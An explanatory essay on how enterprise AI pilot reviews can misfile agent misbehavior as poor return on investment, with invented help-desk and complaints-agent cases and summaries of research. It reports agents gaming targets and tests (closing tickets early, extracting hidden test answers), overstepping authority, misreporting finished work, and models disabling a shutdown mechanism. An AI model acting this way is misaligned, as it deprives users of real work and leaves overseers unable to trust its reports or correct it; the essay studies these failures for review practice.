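# Agent misbehavior recorded as poor return on investment in enterprise AI post-mortems

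## Enterprise agents, failed pilots and the reviews that follow

An AI agent is an AI system that takes several steps and uses tools to pursue a given goal. Companies usually try an agent in a pilot, a limited trial, before deciding whether to use it widely. They stop many pilots because of poor return on investment (ROI), which is the gain minus the cost, divided by the cost. AI safety researchers worry about agents that meet a target in a way that defeats its purpose, act beyond their authority, or give people a false account of their work. A failed pilot can involve both poor ROI and this kind of misbehavior, and its reviewers may record only the poor ROI.

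In an invented example, an office furniture wholesaler gives an agent its customer complaints for twelve weeks. The agent's job is to read each complaint, look up the order and draft a reply, which an employee checks and sends. Managers want to reduce the average time to resolve a complaint, and it falls by half. Then customers write in again about complaints that the system lists as resolved, and employees spend weeks reopening old cases. The finance team values the time saved at $72,000. It counts $60,000 for licenses and computing and $30,000 for the rechecking, so the ROI is (72,000 − 90,000) / 90,000, or −20%. Without the rechecking, it would have been +20%. The team writes "output quality below expectations, review costs too high", and the company stops the pilot.

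A safety researcher would want the transcript, the full record of the agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and outputs. In this invented case, the transcript shows that the agent had found it could change a complaint's status, which nobody had asked it to do. It closed the hard cases as soon as it had drafted a reply, which stopped the clock. Its weekly summaries stated that customers had confirmed the outcome, but the transcript contains no confirmations. The finance team's figures are all correct, but its account includes the agent's conduct only as $30,000 of staff time.

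### What agents do in companies

Published definitions of an agent differ in wording but agree that its main feature is the ability to act. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons with some autonomy and acts toward goals its users specify. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* contrasts agents with ordinary text generators, which may describe what someone should do, while an agent can attempt to do it. In the guide's example of scheduling a meeting, software at the lowest level of autonomy suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the next level, it drafts an invitation for approval. A more autonomous agent books the meeting and notifies the user, and the most autonomous kind watches for changes in people's calendars and reschedules within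 set limits. The furniture company's managers thought they had bought an agent that would draft its work and wait for approval.

Agents first proved useful in software development. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* describes their spread from there into research, customer service, financial planning and supply chains. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that companies most often use agents at scale in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, with large companies well ahead of small ones. Retailers tend to use them for marketing and sales, and manufacturers for inventory and production.

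### From business case to decision

Governments publish their procedures for AI pilots more readily than companies do, and both follow much the same sequence. The Australian Government's *AI transition stages and dimensions* distinguishes a pilot from the proof of concept before it and the production stage after it. The proof of concept is a short, cheap experiment to find out whether the idea is technically feasible. The pilot then puts the system in front of a limited group of real users, with live or nearly live data, and ends in a decision about whether to scale up to everyday use in production.

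Before any of this, someone writes a business case, which sets out the expected costs and benefits. Microsoft advises its customers to measure a baseline at this stage. A baseline is a measured figure, such as an average handling time of eight minutes over 90 days, rather than a general complaint such as "our handle time is too long."

*Pilot*, a chapter of the International Growth Centre's playbook for government AI projects, describes how to run a trial. The team agrees on its metrics and a six-month target, limits the trial to one team, office or use case, sets an end date, and estimates what the system will cost to build, run and maintain. An internal owner is responsible for the result. A technical lead builds the tool, a subject expert checks that its outputs make sense, a real user tests it, and a senior sponsor removes obstacles. The team also agrees beforehand on what would lead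 it to scale up, to fix and extend the pilot, or to stop.

The playbook gives three reasons for stopping: the result does not justify going on, staff resistance is too high, or poor data blocks progress. None of them concerns how the system behaved, so a team whose agent had closed complaints without permission would probably give the first reason. The omission is understandable, because the playbook covers AI tools of every sort and its worked example, a program that flags incomplete applications for building permits, can do far less than an agent with access to a company's software. But a company that reuses such a template for an agent will be using a list of reasons that leaves out misbehavior.

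### The reviews after a failure

A post-mortem, in the broad sense, is a written review of a failed project or outage that records what went wrong and the causes its writers name. An agent's failure can lead to three kinds of document, each written by different people.

The business review assesses whether the project paid off. In *Programme and project benefits evaluation*, Northern Ireland's Department of Finance makes the senior official who owns a project responsible for getting an independent assessment of it, for example from internal auditors. The reviewers compare planned costs and benefits with actual ones and try to explain why particular benefits were or were not achieved. They write for the people who will decide on the next investment. The department acknowledges that the review relies heavily on the business case and cannot produce reliable results without a baseline. Reviewers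 should also note unexpected harms, which the department calls "dis-benefits", so the report could include an agent's conduct if anyone had noticed it.

Reviews on this scale are for projects that survived. NISTA's *International Gate 5 Review* (2026), a workbook from the United Kingdom's infrastructure authority for use abroad, covers benefits, whole-life costs, affordability and value for money, as well as the logs of operational risks and issues. The review typically takes place after two years of service. A pilot that a company stops after twelve weeks gets something closer to the short report template in IGC's *Adapt and scale*, which covers the decision, the results against the metrics, what worked, what did not, the cost and the lessons. The line for what did not work includes the words "and why", so the team can explain the failure fully there if someone has read the transcript.

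Engineers write the second kind of document, mostly for other engineers, to establish what broke and how to keep it from breaking again. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines the engineering post-mortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the steps taken to limit it, its root causes and the follow-up work. Senior engineers review the draft before it goes to a wider group. Common triggers are user-visible downtime, any data loss, an emergency intervention by the on-call engineer, a slow recovery and a monitoring failure. The furniture pilot had no outage and lost no data. It arguably had a monitoring failure, since customers found the problem before any alarm went off, but someone would have had to make that argument and request a post-mortem, which Google allows any stakeholder to do.

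Google's post-mortems are also blameless, which means the people writing them assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. The practice comes from healthcare and avionics, and it lets people report mistakes without fear of punishment. The assumption is sensible for people, but an engineer who makes it about an agent takes for granted that the agent had good intentions, which is what a safety researcher would want to check. The engineer can still record what the agent did, step by step, and that record is useful to later readers even if the stated cause is wrong.

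A security incident report covers who got into which system and under what authority. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, uses the definition in federal law. An incident is an occurrence that endangers information or an information system "without lawful authority", or one that violates the law, security policies or acceptable use policies. Incident handlers, on staff or under contract, confirm that an incident has happened, collect evidence, limit the damage and look for root causes. Their findings go to the company's leadership and lawyers and, where notification rules apply, to people outside the company.

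All seven of Nelson and colleagues' example incidents begin with an attacker. An agent doesn't match these examples well, because it works with credentials that the company issued. The second half of the definition could cover an agent that broke an acceptable use policy, if the company had written one with agents in mind. But nobody stole a password from the furniture company, and its security team may never hear about the complaints.

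### Misbehavior, inability and bad instructions

Here, misbehavior means specification gaming, overreach or deception by an agent, as opposed to an honest error. To illustrate these, suppose a company has an agent compare 500 supplier invoices with the matching purchase orders and list any mismatches.

Specification gaming is meeting the letter of a target or test while defeating its purpose. If the company scores the agent on how few mismatches remain, the agent can widen the permitted price difference until nearly everything matches. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 examples, most of them from games and simulations. In one, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the robot turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

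An agent overreaches when it acts beyond the task or authority it was given. The invoice agent overreaches if it was asked only to compare purchase orders with invoices but edits the orders to make them match. Wang and colleagues use the term "boundary violation" for cases in which an agent reached or acted beyond what its users understood they had delegated. An agent can do this without exceeding its software permissions, because people often grant more permissions than they mean the agent to use.

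An agent engages in deception when it gives people a false picture of what it did or found and its own record shows otherwise. For example, the invoice agent reports that it checked all 500 invoices, but the transcript shows that it opened 120. Reviewers can apply this test without a theory of machine intentions by comparing the report with the record, provided that someone kept the record.

Two other kinds of failure can look the same from outside. In a capability failure, the agent tries to do what was wanted but fails, for example by misreading blurred scans and listing good invoices as bad. In a deployment error, people give the agent the wrong instructions, data or permissions, for example by supplying last year's purchase orders. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in sorting Reddit complaints about agents. It counts posts about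 agents that exceeded the requested scope, took consequential steps without approval or falsely claimed to have finished, and excludes posts about outages or agents that simply could not solve a problem.

The distinction is less clear than the definitions make it seem. Somebody wrote the target that the invoice agent gamed, and a skeptic can fairly call that a deployment error. Krakovna and colleagues partly agree. They blame gaming on the misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, and they add that there is no objective way to tell an undesirable trick from a welcome new solution. Still, a clerk with the same target would know that loosening the tolerance defeats its purpose. And a company that writes "wrong target" in its review has learned something it would have missed by writing "poor quality".

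Overreach presents the same difficulty. The Government of Canada's guide includes an illustrative case much like the furniture company's, in which a service agent that should only draft replies starts triggering ticket closures during a surge in demand. The heading describes the agent as one that "oversteps", but the text explains that certain replies can automatically mark a ticket as resolved unless someone has prevented it. On that reading, the closures come from a default setting. A reviewer would have to look at the tool calls to find out whether the agent changed the status itself or only saved a draft, and would still need a way to tell the causes apart. Wang and colleagues make the general point that the same model can fail differently on the same task under different configurations, because the people who deploy an agent decide how much it does between human checks.

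A company that stops a pilot because the agent could not read blurred scans can reasonably wait a year and try again with a better model. If the agent was gaming its target, a better model with the same target may do no better and may game it more skillfully. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that correct specifications matter more as systems improve, because a very good algorithm might find an intricate way around a slightly faulty specification that a poorer one would miss. Their forecast drew on research on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and reward, and it may not hold for every office agent. A more capable model may also better understand what its users want.

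Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users descriptions of agent failures, and the users thought the failures they rated most severe were also the hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions about scenarios and do not measure what people catch at work. But if they are roughly right, post-mortems are least likely to label the most severe failures accurately.

### The hypothesis and its rival

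The hypothesis is that some pilots that companies recorded as a poor return on investment failed partly because the agent misbehaved, and that reviewers put the misbehavior down as cost, quality or user error. A pilot counts only if the agent gamed its target, exceeded its authority or misreported its work. The misbehavior must also have contributed to the failure, because an agent can cut corners in a pilot that would have lost money anyway. Finally, the review must have left the misbehavior out or called it something else.

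The rival hypothesis, that most pilots fail for ordinary business reasons, is quite plausible. Tinkoff and colleagues at McKinsey report that operating costs lead some companies to limit their use of AI, and they think the limiting factor is increasingly an organization's ability to absorb change. Anthropic lists the main obstacles to building agents as integration with existing systems, access to good data and change management. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) warns that even a proof of concept that performs well is unlikely to have a lasting effect unless planning and governance are in place from the start. McKinsey sells advice and Anthropic sells models, so neither is neutral, but these obstacles are familiar from earlier introductions of office software.

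The two hypotheses are compatible, since one is about "some" pilots and the other about "most". The rival hypothesis is the better starting assumption for any single stopped pilot because it doesn't require anything unusual to have happened. A reviewer needs evidence of what the agent did to overturn it. A low ROI figure doesn't provide that evidence, because the furniture company's ROI would also have been −20% if the agent had simply been bad at its job.

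## How a review can tell misbehavior from incompetence

To tell misbehavior from incompetence, a reviewer has to start with a single failure. Suppose an employee of an insurance company tells the IT help desk that she can't open a shared folder, and an agent takes the ticket. An hour later the ticket is marked "resolved", but the folder still won't open. The agent may have made an honest error, followed a bad instruction, gamed a target or misreported its work, and the reviewer can't tell which from the ticket's status alone.

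A reviewer can try to tell misbehavior from incompetence by asking what information the agent had, whether it used that information, what a more capable agent would have done, whether the agent's report matched its own record, and whether the conduct recurs under other conditions. Such reviews soon use words like "knew" and "lied", which need definitions that refer only to behavior. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as a final response that reports work the agent's own transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. This definition does not depend on intent, so it can also serve as a definition of "lied".

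*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum about investigating models' conduct, distinguishes misalignment, in which a system knowingly violated the user's intent, from a mistake, in which it caused harm without realizing it. What an agent knew is hard to judge, but for a reviewer, "knew" can mean that the information was in the agent's context (the text available to the model when it acted) and that the agent's words or actions show it using that information. The post defines a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behavior across many situations. Saying that an agent "wants" to close tickets quickly therefore implies that it will close them early in other situations too, which a reviewer can test.

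### What investigators need and who has it

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a framework for finding the causes of incidents, which they sort into three groups. They define an incident as an event where the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. Their approach borrows from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a pilot's slip back through supervision to the organization's management.

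System factors stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include training data, human feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its users and tools). Even a developer may not know which of these caused a problem. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o too flattering, the company could only suggest that several training changes, each beneficial alone, had combined badly.

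Contextual factors are specific to a job: a vague or conflicting task, a tool that fails or gives too much access, or information that is missing or false. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer support agent that usually looks up a customer's order history but sometimes hits a limit on the number of lookups and gives generic advice instead.

Cognitive errors are closest to the harm and can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or action. A coding assistant that adds payments to a website might overlook existing code, misunderstand what a subscription is, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out the error handling. Ezell and colleagues stress that these errors are observable flaws and don't imply a human-like mental state.

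The framework has no separate category for misbehavior. It classes manipulating a customer into buying something as a cognitive error, along with overlooking a line of text. Gaming would mostly come under decision-making, as a wrong choice of goal, and the feedback that encouraged it would be a system factor. This grouping makes sense for finding remedies, and Ezell and colleagues allow a cause to belong to more than one group. But a company that counted only its "cognitive errors" couldn't tell from the total how often an agent was unable to do the work and how often it avoided it.

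Investigators need three kinds of information to test these explanations:

- **Activity logs** contain the inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, including prompts, web pages, reasoning text, actions and timestamps.
- **System documentation and access** cover the exact model version, a history of changes and the settings. In serious cases, investigators may also need the model itself so that they can rerun the incident.
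- **Tool information** covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, which errors came back, and the tool's state before, during and after.

Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include redacted logs, version numbers and basic facts about the agent's tools. They want developers and deployers (the companies that run the agents) to keep the complete logs for investigators who ask. No one party is sure to have everything, because developers and deployers have the system details and the reasoning text, while users may be the only ones who know which accounts and permissions they gave the agent. Public incident databases rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, so they usually lack the logs, system details and tool information. Governments can require companies to report this information, but few regulators have the expertise to analyze it.

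The logs may also be gone. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored. Under the 30-day default, if a company reviewed a twelve-week pilot on its last day, the developer's copies from almost all of the first eight weeks would be gone, and the reviewer would depend on whatever the company had saved.

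Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Public information was enough to identify the malicious email and the weak filtering, but not to tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. A reviewer who lacks the transcript of a failed pilot faces the same uncertainty. Ezell and colleagues add that their list of causes is incomplete, that there is little science on how agents process tasks, and that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from writing incidents down.

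### Did the agent have the rule or fact?

The relevant text must have been in the agent's context, which a reviewer can check by reading the system prompt, the user's instructions and the tool outputs. A policy document elsewhere in the company doesn't count. Smyth and colleagues, who had agents review collections of files, counted a file as opened only if a tool call had brought at least one line unique to that file into the context. They also made sure that each collection fit within every model's context window, the most text it can process at once, so a lack of room couldn't explain an unopened file.

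If the rule was missing, a deployment error is the most likely explanation, but the agent might have been able to ask. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps, which were missing values, ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. The agents could ask a simulated colleague questions. Many of the gaps became visible only after an agent had started work, so a reviewer should check when the agent could have noticed the gap and whether it had anyone to ask.

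Unwritten rules are harder for a review to apply. Few help desks, for example, write down that "resolved" means the problem has gone away. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, tells its annotators to work out what a user could reasonably expect from the request, but sensible reviewers may disagree about that.

### Did the agent use what it had?

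Here the reviewer looks for places where the agent quoted the rule, planned around it or searched for more about it. Trinh and colleagues found three patterns in the failures. Some agents asked for help with broad, imprecise questions and didn't correct themselves. In 45% of what the researchers classed as Claude Opus 4.6's alignment failures, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. OpenAI's GPT models more often acted on a wrong belief without noticing that anything was missing. All three patterns can lead to a wrong answer, but the GPT pattern looks most like an honest error. A language model sorted the failures, so the percentages are approximate.

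A reviewer also needs timestamps to know whether an agent recognized a risk when it acted. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) covers 62 trials in which agents set off a hidden security problem. The agents voiced awareness of the risk in 46 of these trials but mentioned the problem in only 13 final reports. Some of the 46 voiced it only afterward, so the count doesn't establish how many recognized the risk when they acted.

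Reasoning text can also leave out the real cause. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's funding email. According to a legal file, the company's main client used the company's product to surveil an ethnic minority. The model disclosed its concerns in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content from the file cut this to 35%, the largest effect of any single change, although ethics was not the reason the model cited most often.

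A remark in the transcript is good evidence that the agent had processed a fact, and weaker evidence that the fact drove its decision. The absence of such a remark proves little, and the transcript may not include the agent's reasoning at all. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analyzed 5,851 real coding sessions and found that only 11.5% contained any reasoning text, with a median length of 40 characters.

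### Would a more capable agent have acted differently?

If the agent was trying to restore access to the folder and failed, a more capable agent with the same aim would have succeeded or recognized that it couldn't. If the agent was trying to close the ticket, a more capable agent with that aim would also have closed it.

A reviewer can test an agent's ability by removing the obstacle it faced. When Trinh and colleagues gave agents all the missing information, the agents completed 75–89% of the tasks. When the agents had to decide for themselves whether to ask for it, they completed 4–24%. They could write the code but were bad at noticing what they didn't know, which is still incompetence, but a test of coding skill wouldn't reveal it. Opening a file, by contrast, takes almost no skill, yet the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

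*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a closer investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to add an automatic error check to a code library and then save its work, but the library already contained many errors, so the check blocked the save. In 13% of runs the model got around the check without fixing the errors. It did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix. The investigators also asked it what someone else should do in that position, and it never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it had not simply misunderstood the job. They concluded that the model was lazy, meaning that it tended to choose the option that took less effort.

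The researchers found no substantial evidence that the model knew the developer would disapprove of its shortcut. They let the model choose how widely a reviewer would look, and a narrow review would have missed the shortcut. The model chose the narrow review no more often after taking the shortcut than after fixing all the errors. The researchers warn that their test may have been confusing, or that the model may have realized it was being tested.

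Comparing the agent with a stronger model can mislead, because the stronger model may have a different aim. *Model Incrimination*, a research paper on the same kind of investigation, reports that reward hacking, or gaming the score, is strategic in the most advanced models but not in weaker ones. It is safer to keep the same model and make the task easier. Even then, one transcript may not be enough. According to the forum post, it is very difficult to tell from a single run whether an agent is seeking the appearance of success or lacks ability, and the question may not even be well defined.

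### Did the report match the record?

Misbehavior is easiest to tell from incompetence if the agent's logs exist. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports.

Not all of these are deception. Yang and colleagues distinguish claims that the record contradicts from claims that go further than the record supports, which may turn out to be true. In one of their cases, an agent added code to create missing database tables and announced that the tables would now exist. The code discarded every instruction, but the agent found this out only after the user complained. It had made the edit, and nothing suggests that it had seen the edit fail, so "careless" fits better than "lied". An agent's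 confession isn't proof either. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, and had to leave 56 unresolved because they couldn't establish the state of the work from the records.

Omissions need more care. Smyth and colleagues found that agents in their experiment falsely described 52.8% of their incomplete reviews as complete and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. They call both misleading, which is fair because they had asked the agents to explain how they scoped the review. In ordinary work, an omission may mean nothing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that final reports mention only about one action in eleven, whether or not the session later needed correction. The reviewer therefore has to decide whether the employee needed the fact the agent left out.

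Reviewers who are short of time should start with the reports that claim completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, all nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but checking the completion claims first takes little effort.

Software can do some of the reading, but the language model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried was too lenient, accepting 37 of the 63 claims that a human reader judged unsupported. Yang and colleagues' newer detector scored 93% on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight. They measured it against their own labels for coding work, so a company with a help desk agent should still have someone check a sample by hand.

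### Does it happen again when conditions change?

The reviewer reruns the task from a saved starting point, changes one thing and counts how often the behavior recurs. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) judges an explanation by whether it predicts the results of such changes. The model Gemma misdescribed a short function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30, which showed that the names had misled the model. Such an investigation cost $1–2 in computing fees, though rerunning an agent that uses live company systems would cost more.

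At the help desk, a reviewer can start by removing any target for closing times. If the early closures stop, the target was probably driving them. The reviewer can also withdraw the agent's permission to close tickets and see whether it passes the problem to a person or finds another way to stop the ticket's timer. Clearer instructions are also worth trying. The forum post describes models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving math problems, which looked like self-preservation. The models stopped doing this when researchers told them which instruction had priority.

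Results like these can be ambiguous. In another case from the post, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt to help another model solve math problems, and it often copied the test answers into the prompt. It stopped when it had to write down after every turn whether it was doing this. The investigators concluded that it had shown poor judgment rather than gamed the test. A skeptic could reply that the model behaved better because it had to account for itself.

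A lack of change isn't conclusive either. In Aditya and Gerson's experiment with the funding email, moving the company's business from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only after they had removed several other reasons for concern. Disclosure fell to about 3% only when they removed several factors together. Someone who tests one factor at a time can miss a cause when other factors mask its effect. A rerun also requires the transcript and a copy of the files as they were. If the employee's folder has since moved to another server, the reviewer can only approximate the original conditions.

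### One closed ticket, several labels

The answers could support any of the four explanations for the closed help desk ticket. The agent may have called the permissions tool, which returned "success" even though the change never took effect. In that case the agent had no sign of trouble and marking the ticket "resolved" was an honest error, though a more careful agent would have tested the folder. Or the agent may have been following a company instruction to mark every ticket "resolved" as soon as it replied, in which case the people who wrote the instruction made the error.

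Now suppose the company scores the agent on closing tickets within an hour. The transcript shows that only the folder's owner can grant access, and the agent notes that this may take a day. It closes the ticket after 58 minutes. In reruns without the time limit, it leaves such tickets open. This is specification gaming. If the agent also writes "access restored and tested" on the ticket, but the transcript contains no permission change or test, the agent is being deceptive too.

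In that last version, the managers set a bad target, the agent gamed it, and the agent misreported what it had done, so all three labels are correct. An agent can also game a target without deceiving anyone. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents got coding tasks with a test that contradicted the assignment, and Kimi K3 cheated to pass the test in 83 of 120 episodes. In 70 of those 83, it clearly explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. An agent that closed the ticket and wrote "closed to meet the deadline, folder still locked" would be doing much the same.

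A form with a single box for the cause makes the reviewer choose one label. A better form would give each label its own line, where the reviewer marks "yes", "no" or "can't tell" and records the evidence. If the company kept only the ticket's status and deleted the transcript, the reviewer should mark most of the lines "can't tell".

### Does an engineer need the motive?

An engineer may object that discussing an agent's aims humanizes software. On this view, the system let the agent close a ticket without confirmation, and the company only needs to fix that control. This objection has considerable merit. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* acknowledges that models may not have coherent motives, since one part of a model may drive an action while another part represents the same action as bad. It also lists ten alarming behaviors for which investigators found a more benign explanation.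 And if the ticketing software requires the employee to confirm that the folder opens before her ticket can be closed, the agent can no longer close it early, whatever its reasons.

Diagnoses of misbehavior and incompetence predict different outcomes if, for example, the company takes away the agent's ability to close tickets and changes nothing else.

| Diagnosis | What will probably happen next | What should end it |
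|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The agent keeps telling employees that their access is back | Repairing the tool, or having the agent test the folder |
| Bad instruction | The agent keeps treating a reply as the end of the job | Rewriting the instruction |
| Specification gaming | The agent finds another way to stop the clock, such as moving the ticket to a category with no time limit | Changing the target |
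| Deception | False notes appear on open tickets and perhaps in other work | Checking the agent's reports against its logs |

These are predictions, and a company would have to test them. The forum post makes a similar argument about an agent that deletes the code that monitors it. If the agent was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should stop it. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will get around the filter. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports that coding agents have already circumvented safeguards against deleting files in order to finish a task, and that users lost important files. The evidence comes from transcripts that people chose to post on X, so a company can't use it to estimate how common this is.

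An engineer who dislikes the word "motive" can write "early closures stop when we remove the time limit", and the next team will know what to change. If the problem is a single locked folder, fixing the control is probably enough. But the distinction between misbehavior and incompetence is worth making when the company plans to try again with a better model or give the same target to fifty more agents.

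## How often agents misbehave on office work in tests and trials

Researchers who test agents can keep every transcript, so they can check how an agent behaved as well as whether it succeeded. Most of the recent evidence comes from programming, database and security tasks, which software can score automatically. These tasks are closer to IT work than to answering customer complaints, so the rates of misbehavior found in them may not hold for every kind of office work.

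### When the instruction leaves something out

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a user's request covers only part of the job. In its running example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the user asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through already, so a simple retry charges the customer twice. The user doesn't know this, but an agent can find out by reading the logs.

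The researchers built 64 tasks of this kind, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each task has five requirements that a program can check, and the opening instruction covers at most two of them. The agent can read files, run experiments and ask questions of a user played by another language model. It can submit its work up to four times. After a failed submission, the user describes one visible consequence, such as the double charge, and asks for a fix.

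With the full specification, the eight strongest of the twelve models met all five requirements on 61–83% of the tasks at the first attempt. With the partial instruction, they did so on 3–28% at the first attempt and 23–63% after four submissions. After feedback, the agents fixed 45% of the reported problems by the next submission and another 15% by the one after, but they often fixed only the case the user had complained about and left the underlying rule broken. They also did worse on the research tasks, where, as in much office work, breaking an unstated requirement doesn't produce an error message.

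Liu and colleagues then audited 100 failed episodes and gave each one a main cause. In 72 of them, the agent had mishandled evidence about what was wanted:

- In 25 episodes, the agent made up its own rule in place of one the project documented, and defended it across submissions.
- In 21, a check that the agent ran showed the violation, but the agent never corrected it.
- In 11, it fixed the reported case and left the rule behind it unmet.
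- In 10, it acted on the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it.
- In 5, it never ran the test that would have settled the matter.

Another 24 episodes ended in collapse, for example with the agent repeating the same tool call. In the remaining 4 episodes, a repair broke something that had worked.

Mishandling evidence is not misbehavior in itself. An agent that fixes one double charge and misses the rest, or that never runs the decisive test, has tried to do the job and fallen short. When an agent trusts a mistaken user, the failure is partly a deployment error, because the person in charge gave it bad information. These groups account for 26 of the 72 episodes.

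The other 46 are harder to classify. An agent whose own check printed a violation had the relevant fact in its context. If it then told the user that everything worked, it gave a false picture of what it had found, unless it had overlooked one line in a long printout, which would be an honest error. The audit sorted episodes by how the agents used evidence, not by what they told the user, so 46 transcripts are worth rereading for misbehavior, but actual cases could be far fewer.

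Some of the shortfall also depends on how people set up the agent. Liu and colleagues prompted the same models either to treat the instruction as complete or to look for what was missing. The eight strongest models scored 16–34 points lower on their first attempt when told to treat the instruction as complete. A company that used that prompt in a pilot would see rework and refunds, and could fairly describe them as "poor output quality."

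### Wrong goals, inventions and knowing errors

In the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues, agents had to notice gaps in a task and ask about them. The researchers had a language model sort more than 3,600 records of failed runs under tool use, logic and alignment. The alignment category sounds closer to misbehavior. It covers runs in which the agent pursued the wrong objective or fabricated information to finish the task.

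For the database tasks, the researchers report the number of failures in each category for four models, with and without the option of asking for help. The totals are 754 failures of logic, 201 of tool use and 192 of alignment. The alignment failures break down as follows, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Label in Trinh and colleagues | What the agent did | Failures | Is it misbehavior? |
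|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Changed the goal from the start without recognizing that it had | 118 | No |
| Self-assessment | Submitted work despite explicit evidence that it was wrong | 58 | Only if it hid the problem |
| Accuracy | Invented something to fill a gap | 10 | Yes, if it passed the invention off as real |
| Completion | Deliberately cut the scope or gamed the evaluation | 6 | Yes |

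Honest errors are the largest group. In one example, a user asked GPT-5.4 to find mentorship badges, but the model left out the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. It was literally pursuing the wrong objective, but the mistake was comparable to an employee misreading an email.

Fabrication can be more troubling. In another run, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to represent "stable economic conditions", although the business documents stated that the column did not exist in the production database. The agent's own record contradicted the query, so a user who received the result without a warning would have been misled.

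The results in the self-assessment group need to be read case by case. The 45% mentioned earlier for Claude Opus 4.6 is nine of twenty runs. Typically, Claude reasoned that the task was impossible and submitted an empty result, which is unhelpful but unlikely to fool anyone.

So between 6 and 74 of the 1,147 failures, or 0.5% to 6.5%, qualify as misbehavior. This range is rough because one run can probably count under more than one heading, and the figures leave out the programming tasks. The results from the model that sorted the failures matched almost perfectly when it repeated the job, which shows that it was consistent but not that it was right. The researchers checked random samples by hand and refined the definitions until they saw no systematic disagreements.

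A larger problem with using these figures to look for hidden misbehavior is that Trinh and colleagues sorted only failures, which leaves out cases where an agent passed a test by gaming it.

### Successes that broke the rules

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have looked for misconduct in runs that seemed to go well.

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. To calculate it, METR gives the model a set of software tasks and estimates how long each would take a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model broke the rules to succeed.

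This scoring choice greatly affected the result when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours when cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours when they were excluded, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considers none of these a reliable measurement. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

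METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Both are specification gaming, and accessing hidden files is arguably also overreach.

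A company that measures a pilot by the number of tasks marked complete is using the same scoring rule that produced the 270-hour figure. Its agent will look better if it cheats, at least until someone has to redo the work. In the furniture company's pilot, the conduct that halved the resolution time also led to the $30,000 of rechecking.

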